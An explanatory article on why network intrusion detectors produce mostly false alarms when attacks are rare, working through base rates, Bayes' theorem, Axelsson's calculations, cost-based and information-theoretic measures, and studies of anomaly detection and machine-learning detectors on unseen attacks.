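# Base rates, false alarms and the limits of network anomaly detection

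## What does a network detector do, and what do its error rates mean?

An intrusion detection system is software that watches activity on a computer or network and alerts a person when some of it looks like an attack or a breach of the owner's rules. The field dates from about 1980. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published by the US standards agency NIST (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), describes the task as monitoring events and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. These include worms, outsiders breaking in over the internet and employees misusing their access, but also mistakes, such as someone mistyping an address and trying to connect to the wrong machine.

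Some of these systems run on a single computer and read its records. A network detector examines traffic at a point that the traffic has to cross, often the border between an organisation and the internet.

### What a sensor records

Data crosses a network in packets, small units that each carry a header (sender, recipient, protocol) and usually some content. The manual of Zeek, an open-source traffic monitor, shows one web request both as a packet and as a summary on its page about the connection log, *conn.log*. In June 2020 a machine with the internal address 192.168.4.76 fetched a page from testmyids.com. The request packet contains the site's name, the GET command that asks for the page and the name of the program that sent it. Zeek's log line for the same exchange omits the site's name but contains the two addresses and port numbers, the start time, a duration of about a quarter of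 a second, 77 bytes of content in one direction and 295 in the other, and a code for a normal close. The manual describes such a line as "who is talking to whom, when, for how long, and with what protocol".

Much monitoring uses a similar kind of summary, the flow. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard on the subject, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some interval and have certain properties in common. Traditionally, these are the source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. A flow record adds measurements, such as the total number of bytes, and in everyday use "flow" means the record. Flow records normally leave out the packets' content, so an organisation can keep far more flow records than packets.

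Zeek's documentation describes its logs as free of judgement. A detector adds the judgement, and it has to apply it to some unit, called an event. The web request above took ten packets, which make one line in Zeek's log but two flows under the five-property definition, because that definition separates the two directions of a conversation. An event can also be everything one machine did in a day, or a whole network's day. The choice of event affects how many mistakes a given error rate produces. A detector that errs on one harmless event in a thousand makes about one mistake in three years if each event is a whole network's day, and perhaps thousands a day if each event is a packet. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, treated ten log records as one event and conceded that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by doing so.

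### Signatures and profiles

A signature detector compares traffic with descriptions of known attacks. One example in Scarfone and Mell is an e-mail with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe, which are characteristic of a known piece of malware. If the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, the signature no longer matches. A detector that compares one packet or log entry at a time with its list of signatures will also miss an attack with several steps if no single step is incriminating.

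Rules of this kind are still in daily use. In the open-source engine Suricata, a rule consists of an action (such as raising an alert), a header that specifies the protocol, addresses, ports and direction, and options that describe what to look for. The example rule in Suricata's *Rules Format* fires on an outgoing web request whose address contains the word "rule". It is only a teaching example, but someone looking up the rules of chess could trigger it. The detector would then be working exactly as written, even though there was no attack.

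An anomaly detector builds a profile of normal activity by monitoring a network during a training period of days or weeks, then flags departures from that profile. It holds no descriptions of attacks. In Scarfone and Mell's example, web traffic averages 13% of the bandwidth at the internet border during working hours, and the detector alerts an administrator when the share rises well above that. Such a detector can flag a new kind of attack if the attack disturbs something in the profile, as a new type of malware would if it started sending e-mails in bulk. It would also flag a large file transfer that the maintenance staff run once a month, if the transfer did not fall in the training period.

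A signature alert identifies the suspected attack, so the analyst has something definite to check. An anomaly alert shows that a quantity is unusual, and Scarfone and Mell warn that analysts often find it hard to work out why the alert fired, let alone whether it is right. Researchers proposed combining the methods as early as 1988, and most products use both. But a signature has to be based on a known attack, and Axelsson left open whether anyone could detect new kinds of intrusion without anomaly detection.

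### Four outcomes

Whatever method a detector uses, each event is either harmful or harmless, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not. Suppose, with figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy, that a detector classifies 10,000 connections, of which 100 belong to an attack.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
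| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. In medicine it is called prevalence. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, recall or sensitivity, is the share of harmful connections that set off an alarm. In the first column, that is 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless connections that set off an alarm. In the second column, that is 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. In the top row, that is 90 of 189, or 48%.

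The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false, and "false alarm rate" can mean either. Axelsson defines the phrase as the false positive rate, but elsewhere in the same article he writes of a false alarm rate of 50% where he evidently means that half the alarms are false. In the table, the false positive rate is 1% and the share of alarms that are false is 52%, so confusing them produces an error of about a factor of fifty.

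On a live network, nobody can fill in the whole table. Analysts investigate alarms, so with enough work they can complete the top row and calculate the precision. They do not investigate events that raised no alarm, so they do not know how many of those were attacks and cannot compute a detection rate. Testers get around this by planting their own attacks, but the detection rate they measure applies to attacks like the ones they planted.

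The two error rates also trade off against each other. Many detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the detector catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events. A detector that flags everything has a 100% detection rate and a 100% false positive rate.

### From error rates to precision

Testers measure the detection rate and the false positive rate, but the person looking at an alarm wants to know the precision. Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning a conditional probability around, connects them. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. Out of all events, a share b × d are harmful and raise an alarm. A further share (1 − b) × f are harmless and raise an alarm anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

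precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With the numbers from the table, this gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), which is 48% again. Axelsson calls precision the "Bayesian detection rate", and doctors call it the positive predictive value.

The theorem has a second form that is easier to do in one's head. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, so a base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. If we divide the true alarms by the false alarms, and not by all alarms, the formula splits into two factors:

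odds after an alarm = odds before × (d / f)

The factor d / f is the likelihood ratio. In the table it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, so an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to 90:99.

This form separates the detector, described by the likelihood ratio, from the network it runs on, described by the odds before the alarm. In medicine, a test's error rates in theory do not depend on how common the disease is. But Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which tests had higher false positive rates where the disease was more common, while their detection rates hardly changed. Error rates depend on who is tested, and there is no reason to expect network detectors to be free of this problem.

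### The patient with a positive test

Axelsson gives a medical example before his intrusion calculation, where the base rate is even lower. A test comes back positive for 99% of people who have a disease and negative for 99% of people who do not. One person in 10,000 has the disease. How likely is it that a patient who tests positive is ill?

The formula gives (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0098, or about 1%. In odds form, 1 to 9,999 multiplied by 99 is 1 to 101.

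If a million people take the test, 100 of them are ill, and the test detects 99 of these. The other 999,900 are healthy, but the test wrongly gives 1% of them, or 9,999 people, a positive result. So 10,098 people test positive, and 99 of them are ill. This happens even though the test is working properly. A positive result raises a patient's chance of being ill about a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 102, but the chance is still small because it was so small to begin with. If the disease affected one person in 100, a positive result on the same test would mean an even chance of being ill.

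Axelsson admits that the answer surprised him too. Doctors also struggle with such problems, as Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found when they gave 24 experienced physicians a similar one about bowel cancer, with a prevalence of 0.3%, a detection rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 3%. A patient who tests positive has about a 5% chance of having the cancer, but the physicians' answers ranged from 1% to 99%, according to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015). Psychologists distinguish two mistakes. People take the detection rate for the precision ("the test catches 99% of cases, so I am 99% likely to be ill"), or they ignore the base rate. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes the two as intertwined.

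Presenting the figures differently helps a good deal. When Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave another 24 physicians the same facts as counts of patients, 16 found the answer. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) gave 329 medical and psychology students the same problem as counts and as odds. For a single positive test, 36.2% solved it with counts and 21.6% with odds. For two positive tests in a row, more students solved it with odds (10.6%) than with counts (4.9%).

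The second task shows why the odds form is useful. In the students' problem, 10 people in 1,000 carry a virus, so the odds are 10 to 990, and each positive result multiplies them by 8. The odds are 80 to 990 after one positive test, a chance of about 7%, and 640 to 990 after two, a chance of about 39%. The second multiplication is valid only if the two tests err independently, as Schulz and colleagues assumed. Two network detectors that read the same flows may well both raise a false alarm on the same harmless file transfer, and then the second alarm adds much less evidence than its likelihood ratio suggests.

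### Why "99% accurate" says so little

In the medical example, the 99% applied separately to the ill and to the healthy. "Accuracy" usually means the share of all verdicts that are correct, which is a nearly worthless measure when the event is rare. Among the million people, the test gives 990,000 correct results, or 99%. A test that always answered "healthy" would be right about 999,900 of them, or 99.99%, without finding a single patient. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, state the general rule: a classifier that always answers "no" has an accuracy of one minus the base rate. A detector's near-perfect accuracy in a research paper may therefore mean little if attacks are rare.

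A negative result is no better as evidence. Only one of the 989,902 people whom the test clears is ill, but declaring everyone healthy without a test would be wrong about only 100 people in a million. Almost any detector is nearly always right when it reports nothing, because there is rarely anything to report.

Lowering the test's false positive rate would improve its precision far more than raising its detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would find one more patient in the million, and precision would stay at about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% instead would reduce the false positives from 9,999 to about 100, and about half of all positive results would be correct.

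## Why does a low base rate make most alarms false?

Attacks on a computer network are usually rarer than the disease in the medical example. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) calculated the consequences for a small hypothetical installation, and he kept the same figures in the longer 2000 version.

### Two intrusions in a million records

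The installation has a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. With detailed logging switched on, it produces about 1,000,000 audit records a day, each a log entry of something a user or program did. Axelsson assumes one or two attempted intrusions a day and uses two in his calculation. He estimates that the average intrusion affects ten records, based on an earlier study of the traces intrusions left in the logs of SunOS, a version of Unix. So 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, and the base rate is 2 in 100,000.

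He then treats every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Suppose the detector catches both and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It raises one false alarm a day on average, so two alarms in three are real (66%, as Axelsson gives it). If it catches only 70% of intrusions, which he considers more realistic, precision is 58%. The same formula gives the precision for higher false positive rates:

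| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if it detects every intrusion | Precision if it detects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

When attacks are rare, a detector that correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless events can still produce about 50 false alarms for every real one. At that rate, Axelsson warns, people will stop caring when an alarm goes off.

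As with the medical test, the detection rate matters much less than the false positive rate. The detection rate applies to only two events a day, so raising it from 70% to 100% adds 0.6 real alarms a day. The false positive rate applies to the other 99,998 events, so cutting it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 removes 90 false alarms a day. Axelsson concludes that how well a detector suppresses false alarms limits its performance, and that the number of false alarms should be compared with the expected number of intrusions. Almost any detector looks good when its false alarms are compared with the number of harmless events, as they are in the false positive rate.

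### The largest false positive rate a target allows

The precision formula can be turned around to give the error rate that a detector may have. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and q for the precision we want, the largest allowed false positive rate is

f = d × b / (1 − b) × (1 − q) / q

When b is small, b / (1 − b) is almost equal to b. For a precision of 50% the last factor is 1, so the false positive rate can be at most about the detection rate times the base rate. In other words, mistakes on harmless events have to be about as rare as attacks. A precision of 90% requires a rate nine times lower than that, and a precision of 10% allows one nine times higher. For a detector that catches 70% of attacks, the limits are:

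| Base rate | For 10% precision | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 130,000 |
| 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 640,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 13 million |

Perfect detection would loosen each of these limits by a factor of only 1.4. The low rates are also hard to verify. To confirm a false positive rate of 1 in 640,000, a tester has to run the detector on several million events known to be harmless.

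### Records, events and machines

Grouping records in tens does not change Axelsson's base rate, since 20 in 1,000,000 equals 2 in 100,000, but it reduces the number of alarms. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that classifies single records raises ten false alarms a day, and one that classifies groups of ten raises one.

Counting by host-day, meaning everything one machine did in a day, also changes the base rate. Suppose the installation has 40 machines and the two intrusions hit different ones. Then 2 host-days in 40 are harmful, a base rate of 5%. For each unit, the table shows the highest false alarm rate at which half the alarms are real, assuming the detector catches 70% of the harmful units.

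| Unit | Units a day | Harmful units | Allowed false positive rate | False alarms a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 in 71,000 | 14 |
| Event of ten records | 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 71,000 | 1.4 |
| Host-day | 40 | 2 | 1 in 27 | 1.4 |

A false positive rate of 1 in 27 host-days looks far easier to achieve than 1 in 71,000 events, but both allow 1.4 false alarms a day. Each host-day contains 2,500 events, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless events would also wrongly flag about 2.5% of harmless host-days if it flagged every machine with at least one alarm. Judging whole host-days helps only if the detector uses a day's evidence better than it would by judging each event separately.

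For this reason Gu, Fogla and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, recommend comparing detectors only on the same unit and the same data. A tester can sometimes convert one unit into another, for instance by calling a flow malicious if it contains a malicious packet, but cannot convert between packets and the calls a program makes to its operating system.

When a detector judges very small units, such as packets, it can raise far more false alarms than analysts can examine. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, starts from a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour. He assumes that a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, a rate he took from a 2018 paper, and that an analyst can examine 12 alerts an hour. That gives about 442,700 false positives an hour, which would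 require nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. By the same arithmetic, a single analyst could keep up only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than 1 packet in 10 million.

Erbacher asks readers to focus on the order of magnitude, not the exact number of staff. But his calculation assumes that someone examines each flagged packet separately, although thousands may come from one file transfer. He also doesn't establish that the 2018 paper measured its rate per packet. He concedes that judging whole sessions is "less problematic" and recommends research into removing duplicate alerts. His figures are a good argument against sending packet-level alerts straight to people, but a weaker one against anomaly detection in general.

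### How published detectors compared with the requirement

In the 2000 version, Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement of a 70% detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. He found only three usable studies, and where they gave a range, he used the most favorable value.

For anomaly detection, he used a 1993 study by Helman and Liepins. It covered a statistical detector they claimed was close to optimal and their earlier tool, Wisdom and Sense. Both had false positive rates at least ten times higher than the requirement.

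Signature detectors did better in a test that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The testers inserted attacks into simulated traffic modelled on that of an Air Force base. The best detector came close to the requirement, but two others had false positive rates at least ten times higher. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that the detectors' designers had not seen. False positive rates did not rise, but Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks and left the background traffic much the same. He could not check, because US export restrictions kept the data from him.

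In the third study, Warrender and colleagues (1999) examined the sequences of operating-system calls made by nine privileged Unix programs. Two of the six methods came close to meeting the requirement.

Several systems had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. At Axelsson's base rate, between 1 alarm in 10 and 1 in 1,000 from such systems would be real. He concluded that anomaly detection might have "a long way to go", and that signature detection could come close to a low enough rate, at least in tests. A year earlier he had doubted that even signature detectors could reach one.

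The evidence for the contrast between the two methods is thin, because the verdict on anomaly detection depends on one study of two statistical tools. Axelsson did not count Warrender's methods as anomaly detectors, although Warrender's team trained them on normal behaviour in the hope that abnormal sequences would stand out. If they do count, anomaly detection had already come close to the requirement, though it only had to learn the normal behaviour of nine programs, a much narrower task than learning that of a whole network.

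Erbacher saw little progress two decades later. He used a false positive rate of 0.37% in his calculation, which is no better than the 0.31% that Lee and Stolfo reported in 1998. At that 0.37% rate, with Axelsson's base rate and a 70% detection rate, about one alarm in 265 would be real. Erbacher estimates that false positives have fallen tenfold at best since Axelsson wrote, while traffic has grown by much more.

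He also found that researchers use the same terms for different quantities, which makes such comparisons unreliable. In the papers he read, "false alarm rate" could have either of its two usual meanings, or it could mean the share of attacks that the detector missed, or the sum or average of two error rates. "Detection rate" could mean recall, precision or even the share of harmless events that the detector correctly let through. One survey put the detection rates of three papers side by side, although each paper had computed the rate differently. Many of Erbacher's examples came from the first pages of a Google Scholar search, so they don't establish how common the problem is, but researchers are likely to find and cite these papers.

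### Are the assumptions right?

Axelsson called his base rate "subjective" and asked for measurements. In 1999 he wrote that he had based it on the DARPA test. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) reports that this test contained 43 attacks in 660,000 network sessions, or 6.5 in 100,000. The testers decided how many attacks to insert, so this isn't a measurement of a real network either. Still, it shows how sensitive precision is to the base rate. With a detection rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, raising the base rate from 2 to 6.5 in 100,000 raises precision from 58% to 82%. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision rises only from 1.4% to 4.4%.

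A more serious objection is that real networks are under attack all the time. Axelsson expected the volume of audit data to grow faster than the number of attacks, and added that if attacks ever became common enough to affect his calculation, "say 30% or more", the installation would have a serious problem anyway. But attack rates far below 30% affect the calculation. A detector with a detection rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 reaches 50% precision when 1 event in 700 is an attack, which is about 140 events a day at his installation. A server exposed to automated password guessing might well see more than that.

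Frequent attacks such as password guessing make precision high only if the analyst wants to hear about every attempt. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 daily events are password-guessing attempts, and two of them succeed. The detector raises 700 real alarms and 99 false ones, for a precision of 88%. If the analyst only wants to know about the successful attempts, at most 2 of the 799 alarms are useful.

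Intrusions can also leave more than ten records, as Axelsson admitted can happen when an intruder uses a stolen identity for some time. This makes detection easier, since the detector has to flag only one of them. If an intrusion leaves ten records and the detector has an independent 11% chance of flagging each, it catches the intrusion about 70% of the time. Records of the same intrusion are unlikely to be independent, so the real gain is probably smaller.

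Multiple traces can also make precision look better than it is. Suppose each of the two daily intrusions touches 50 events. The base rate is now 1 in 1,000, and a detector with a 70% detection rate and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,400 raises about 70 real alarms and 70 false ones. Half of the alarms are real, but the real ones all come from the same two intrusions. If each false alarm has a different cause, the analyst has about 72 separate cases to investigate, and two of them are intrusions.

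### Is 50% the limit of what people tolerate?

Axelsson's requirement also depends on a claim about how people respond to false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, his security officer receives about three alarms a day, which is hardly any work, but Axelsson worried that the officer would stop believing them. He had no experiments on intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. From these he considered 50% false alarms a very conservative limit, at which most operators would already have lost faith in the system.

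*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the effect of the false alarm rate on 52 volunteers recruited at a US university, most of them through computing courses and mailing lists. They judged 50 simulated alarms about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two distant cities in less time than it takes to travel between them. In one group 25 of the alarms were false (50%), and in the other 43 were (86%). Nobody told the volunteers how reliable the system was.

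The group with 86% false alarms took about 40% longer, with a median of 18.8 minutes against 13.4. The median precision of its volunteers' decisions to pass an alarm on was 33%, against 80% in the other group. The share of real alarms passed on did not differ significantly between the groups, but the 86% group saw only seven real alarms, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

The higher share of false alarms could explain the drop in precision even if people judged alarms equally well. A person who reviews alarms is a second detector, so the same arithmetic applies. On average, the volunteers in the 50% group passed on 78% of the real alarms with a precision of 80%, which implies that they passed on roughly 20% of the false ones. Someone who passed on real and false alarms at these rates, but received 7 real and 43 false alarms, would have a precision of about 39%. The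 86% group had a median precision of 33% and a mean of 42%. Its members also gave the right answer about three times in four, as often as the others did.

The experiment found no collapse of trust above 50%, but it lasted less than an hour, and trust may take weeks of false alarms to wear out.

### When is an unreliable alarm worth answering?

Precision also doesn't account for the consequences of mistakes. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) point out in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* that a detector can reach the highest possible precision by letting its false positive rate go to zero, even if its detection rate also goes to zero and it misses almost every attack. They propose plotting the detection rate against precision so that an operator can see both.

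Gaffney and Ulvila proposed in 2001 to choose a detector's settings by expected cost, and their later article sets out the method in full. Let C be the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. After each report from the detector, the operator takes whichever action is cheaper on average, so the expected cost per event, in units of one false alarm, is

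min{C(1 − d)b, (1 − f)(1 − b)} + min{Cdb, f(1 − b)}

The first part covers events without an alarm, and the second covers events with one. In each pair, the first quantity is the cost of doing nothing and the second is the cost of responding.

An alarm is therefore worth answering whenever its precision exceeds 1 / (C + 1). Ulvila and Gaffney's main example uses a cost ratio of C = 500, so the threshold is about 0.2%. At that ratio, an alarm with a precision of 2%, which Axelsson expected everyone to ignore, would be well worth answering.

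They apply the method to a detector similar to one from the DARPA test. At that test's base rate, the setting with the lowest expected cost detects 72% of intrusions and has a false positive rate of 15 in 100,000. Precision is then about 24%, or three false alarms for each real one, and missed intrusions still account for nearly all of the expected cost. If intrusions were much rarer, a stricter setting would have a lower expected cost. Below about 7 intrusions in 100 million sessions, it would be best to ignore the alarms, and above about 7 in 1,000, it would be best to treat every session as an intrusion. The right false positive rate therefore depends on how hostile the network is and what the owner stands to lose.

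Gu and colleagues object that nobody knows C. They calculate that if C is too low or too high, the expected cost doesn't depend on the detector's error rates. For a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and a detection rate of 90%, this happens when C is below about 110 or above about 1 million. They consider this a flaw, but it may be correct, because a detector has no value to someone who would ignore all of its alarms or respond to every event regardless.

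Their other, more damaging objection is that the method assumes C is constant, whereas the relative cost of the two mistakes changes with their number. The hundredth false alarm of the day probably does more harm than the first, because by then it is taking time away from real alarms.

### An alternative from information theory

Gu and colleagues propose a measure without costs, which they call intrusion detection capability. Before the detector reports, an observer is uncertain whether an event is harmful, and information theory measures this uncertainty as entropy. The report removes some of it. The capability is the share removed:

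C_ID = (H(X) − H(X|Y)) / H(X)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty before the report and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after it. The result ranges from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one.

This measure also shows that when attacks are rare, reducing false positives helps more than reducing missed attacks. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, and with the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks both at 10%, the capability is 0.14. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises it to 0.31, while cutting the share of missed attacks to 1% raises it only to 0.18.

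Unlike precision, capability also penalises a detector for missing attacks. Gu and colleagues compare a detector that misses 1% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.2% with one that misses 30% and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The second detector has higher precision, 0.70% against 0.49%, but lower capability, 0.34 against 0.49.

However, the measure gives little weight to false alarms. In Axelsson's example with 70% detection, raising the false positive rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 cuts precision from 58% to 1.4%, but capability only from 0.60 to 0.36. The measure can also favor a detector with lower precision. Gu and colleagues ran two detectors on about six hours of campus web traffic into which they had injected attacks. PAYL, an anomaly detector that examines byte frequencies in packets, scored 0.033 at its best setting. Snort, a signature detector, scored 0.008,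 partly because the attack tool tried to evade it. PAYL was clearly better by this measure, but the error rates they report imply that about 1 in 650 of its alarms was real, compared with about 1 in 7 of Snort's.

Using this measure still means choosing costs. Cárdenas and colleagues proved that maximising it is the same as minimising an expected cost, where the error rates and the base rate determine the cost of each outcome. For one detector from the DARPA test, a missed attack costs 15.5 and a false alarm 0.22, a ratio of about 72. An attack that the detector catches costs 2.8, or 13 times as much as a false alarm. An operator who tunes a detector by this measure accepts the costs it implies, which are unlikely to match the organisation's actual losses.

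### Waiting before acting

The methods so far assume that the operator decides on each alarm when it arrives. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, consider users instead of single events and allow the operator to wait. Because few users are hackers, a user flagged by a good detector may still be more likely to be innocent. Acting on every signal is expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

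They therefore calculate how long to wait after a signal before acting on it. The optimal waiting time is often difficult to apply, so they also derive a simpler, short-sighted rule. In their simulations, this rule did better than policies often used in practice, including "m-strike" policies, under which the operator acts after a fixed number of signals. Waiting lets the detector collect more evidence on the same user, but it also gives a real intruder more time to do damage.

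## Why is normal traffic so hard to define?

The calculations so far assumed a false positive rate. For an anomaly detector, that rate depends on how well its profile describes harmless network activity, which is hard to describe.

The approach goes back to 1987, when the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed detecting break-ins from statistical profiles of how people use a computer. She reasoned that exploiting a weakness in a system requires using the system abnormally, so abnormal use should reveal the break-in. IDES, an early detector of this kind, kept a profile of each user's login frequency, password failures, session length and use of computing resources.

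Denning's assumption affects the detection rate, because if attacks look unusual, a detector that flags unusual events will catch them. Precision depends on the converse, that unusual events are attacks. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) argue that researchers took the converse for granted too, then applied both assumptions to whole networks almost unchanged. Denning had left open whether anyone could tell anomalies caused by intrusions from other anomalies, and Gates and Taylor complained that nineteen years later researchers still had not tried to find out.

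### Unusual events that are harmless

Researchers who investigated network anomalies often found no attacker behind them. A 1990 study of a computer science department's network attributed its anomalies to a storm of broadcast messages, a "babbling" machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. In 2005 Lakhina and colleagues sorted the anomalies that their method detected into eight classes, and only four (denial-of-service attacks, port scans, network scans and worms) could be malicious. The other four included outages, very large transfers between two machines and flash crowds, in which many people visit the same site at once. The number of classes doesn't show what share of the anomalies were attacks.

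The same event can have a harmful or a harmless explanation. In an example from Stanford lecture notes, a user's login fails 10,000 times. Someone may be guessing the password, or the user may have changed it and forgotten to update a script. The traffic could look the same either way, so the analyst has to ask the user.

Attacks can also look normal. Tan, Killourhy and Maxion showed in 2002 that an attacker could find the blind spots of an anomaly detector monitoring a single computer and modify an attack until it fell within them. They expected the same method would probably work against network detectors.

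Whether an event is harmful also depends on the owner's rules. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer file sharing, which a military site may forbid and a university may consider normal. Suppose a detector raises 100 alarms and 80 are about file sharing. Its precision is at least 80% at the military site and at most 20% at the university, although the detector and the traffic are identical. A detector's published false positive rate therefore depends on whose policy defines an attack. Many researchers adopted the policy behind the DARPA test, which counted scans as attacks because they mattered to the US military.

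### Learning from one class

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning worked so well for recognising printed characters, translating text and filtering spam, while hardly anyone used it to detect intrusions on real networks. They found Snort, a signature detector, in operation instead.

Sommer and Paxson attribute part of the difficulty to how anomaly detectors learn. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, and it only has to find a boundary between them. An anomaly detector learns from normal traffic alone and has to treat everything else as suspicious, which they call the closed-world assumption. Suppose a detector records the duration and volume of each session during training, and the sessions form a few clusters. A new session that falls between two clusters may be an attack, or it may be ordinary activity that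 did not occur during training. The detector has no examples of attacks to help it tell which.

Sommer and Paxson accept that the assumption can work if the model of normal is very precise or if mistakes do little harm. Neither condition holds for a network. A shop loses almost nothing when it recommends the wrong product, but an analyst has to investigate every false alarm, and a missed intrusion can cause serious damage.

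In "Outside the Closed World" (2010), Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning is better at finding variants of known attacks than at finding new ones, because it is good at recognising things similar to what it has already seen. This undermines the main reason for using anomaly detection, which is that it might catch attacks nobody has described.

### Have later detectors proved them wrong?

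In Security Boulevard's *Network Anomaly Detection Track Record in Real Life?* (2018), a practitioner wrote that no true anomaly-based network detector had ever succeeded commercially or in operation, apart from small successes such as detecting port scans, but described this view as a "long-held impression".

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested a claim very close to Sommer and Paxson's conclusion. Zaro trained four detectors on both harmless flows and attacks from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public benchmark of labelled flows from five days of traffic. Two of the detectors, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, and the other two are neural networks. Zaro set the detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of harmless flows.

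Zaro then tested each detector in three ways. The first test used new flows from the attack families in the detector's training data. For the second, Zaro altered such flows to evade detection, changing only features that an attacker can influence, such as packet sizes and timing, and at most roughly doubling a typical feature. For the third, Zaro left out each of the six attack families in turn, retrained the detector on the remaining data and tested it on the missing family. For comparison, Zaro trained two anomaly detectors on harmless flows only.

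| Detector | Known attacks | Altered known attacks | Unseen families (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |
| Isolation forest (harmless flows only) | | | 10.5% |
| Autoencoder (harmless flows only) | | | 4.6% |

The altered attacks are variants of known ones, and all four detectors still caught more than 90% of them. They did much worse on average on unseen families, though results varied widely between families. All four caught distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, even when these were missing from training. Zaro suggests this is because the training data still contained ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which look similar. XGBoost caught only 10% of unseen port scans and 4% of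 unseen password guessing. Chance also affected the results, as the transformer caught 88% of unseen botnet flows in one of five runs and none in the other four.

Results on a second benchmark, from 2018, were better. The random forest caught 83% of unseen attacks on average and XGBoost caught 71%. Both mainly missed port scans and web attacks. Zaro also cites earlier work by Sarhan and colleagues, whose detectors caught most unseen attack types but failed on types whose features differed greatly from those of the training attacks.

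Learning from known attacks helps find some new ones, but mostly ones that resemble the old. This fits what Sommer and Paxson wrote about similarity, although the random forest did better than their conclusion might suggest. The evidence is limited because Zaro's work is a single-author preprint on benchmark data, and two of the six families in the first benchmark had very few test flows.

A 1% false positive rate is also too high for rare attacks. At Axelsson's base rate, about one in 660 alarms from the random forest would be real on unseen attacks, and about one in 4,800 from the isolation forest.

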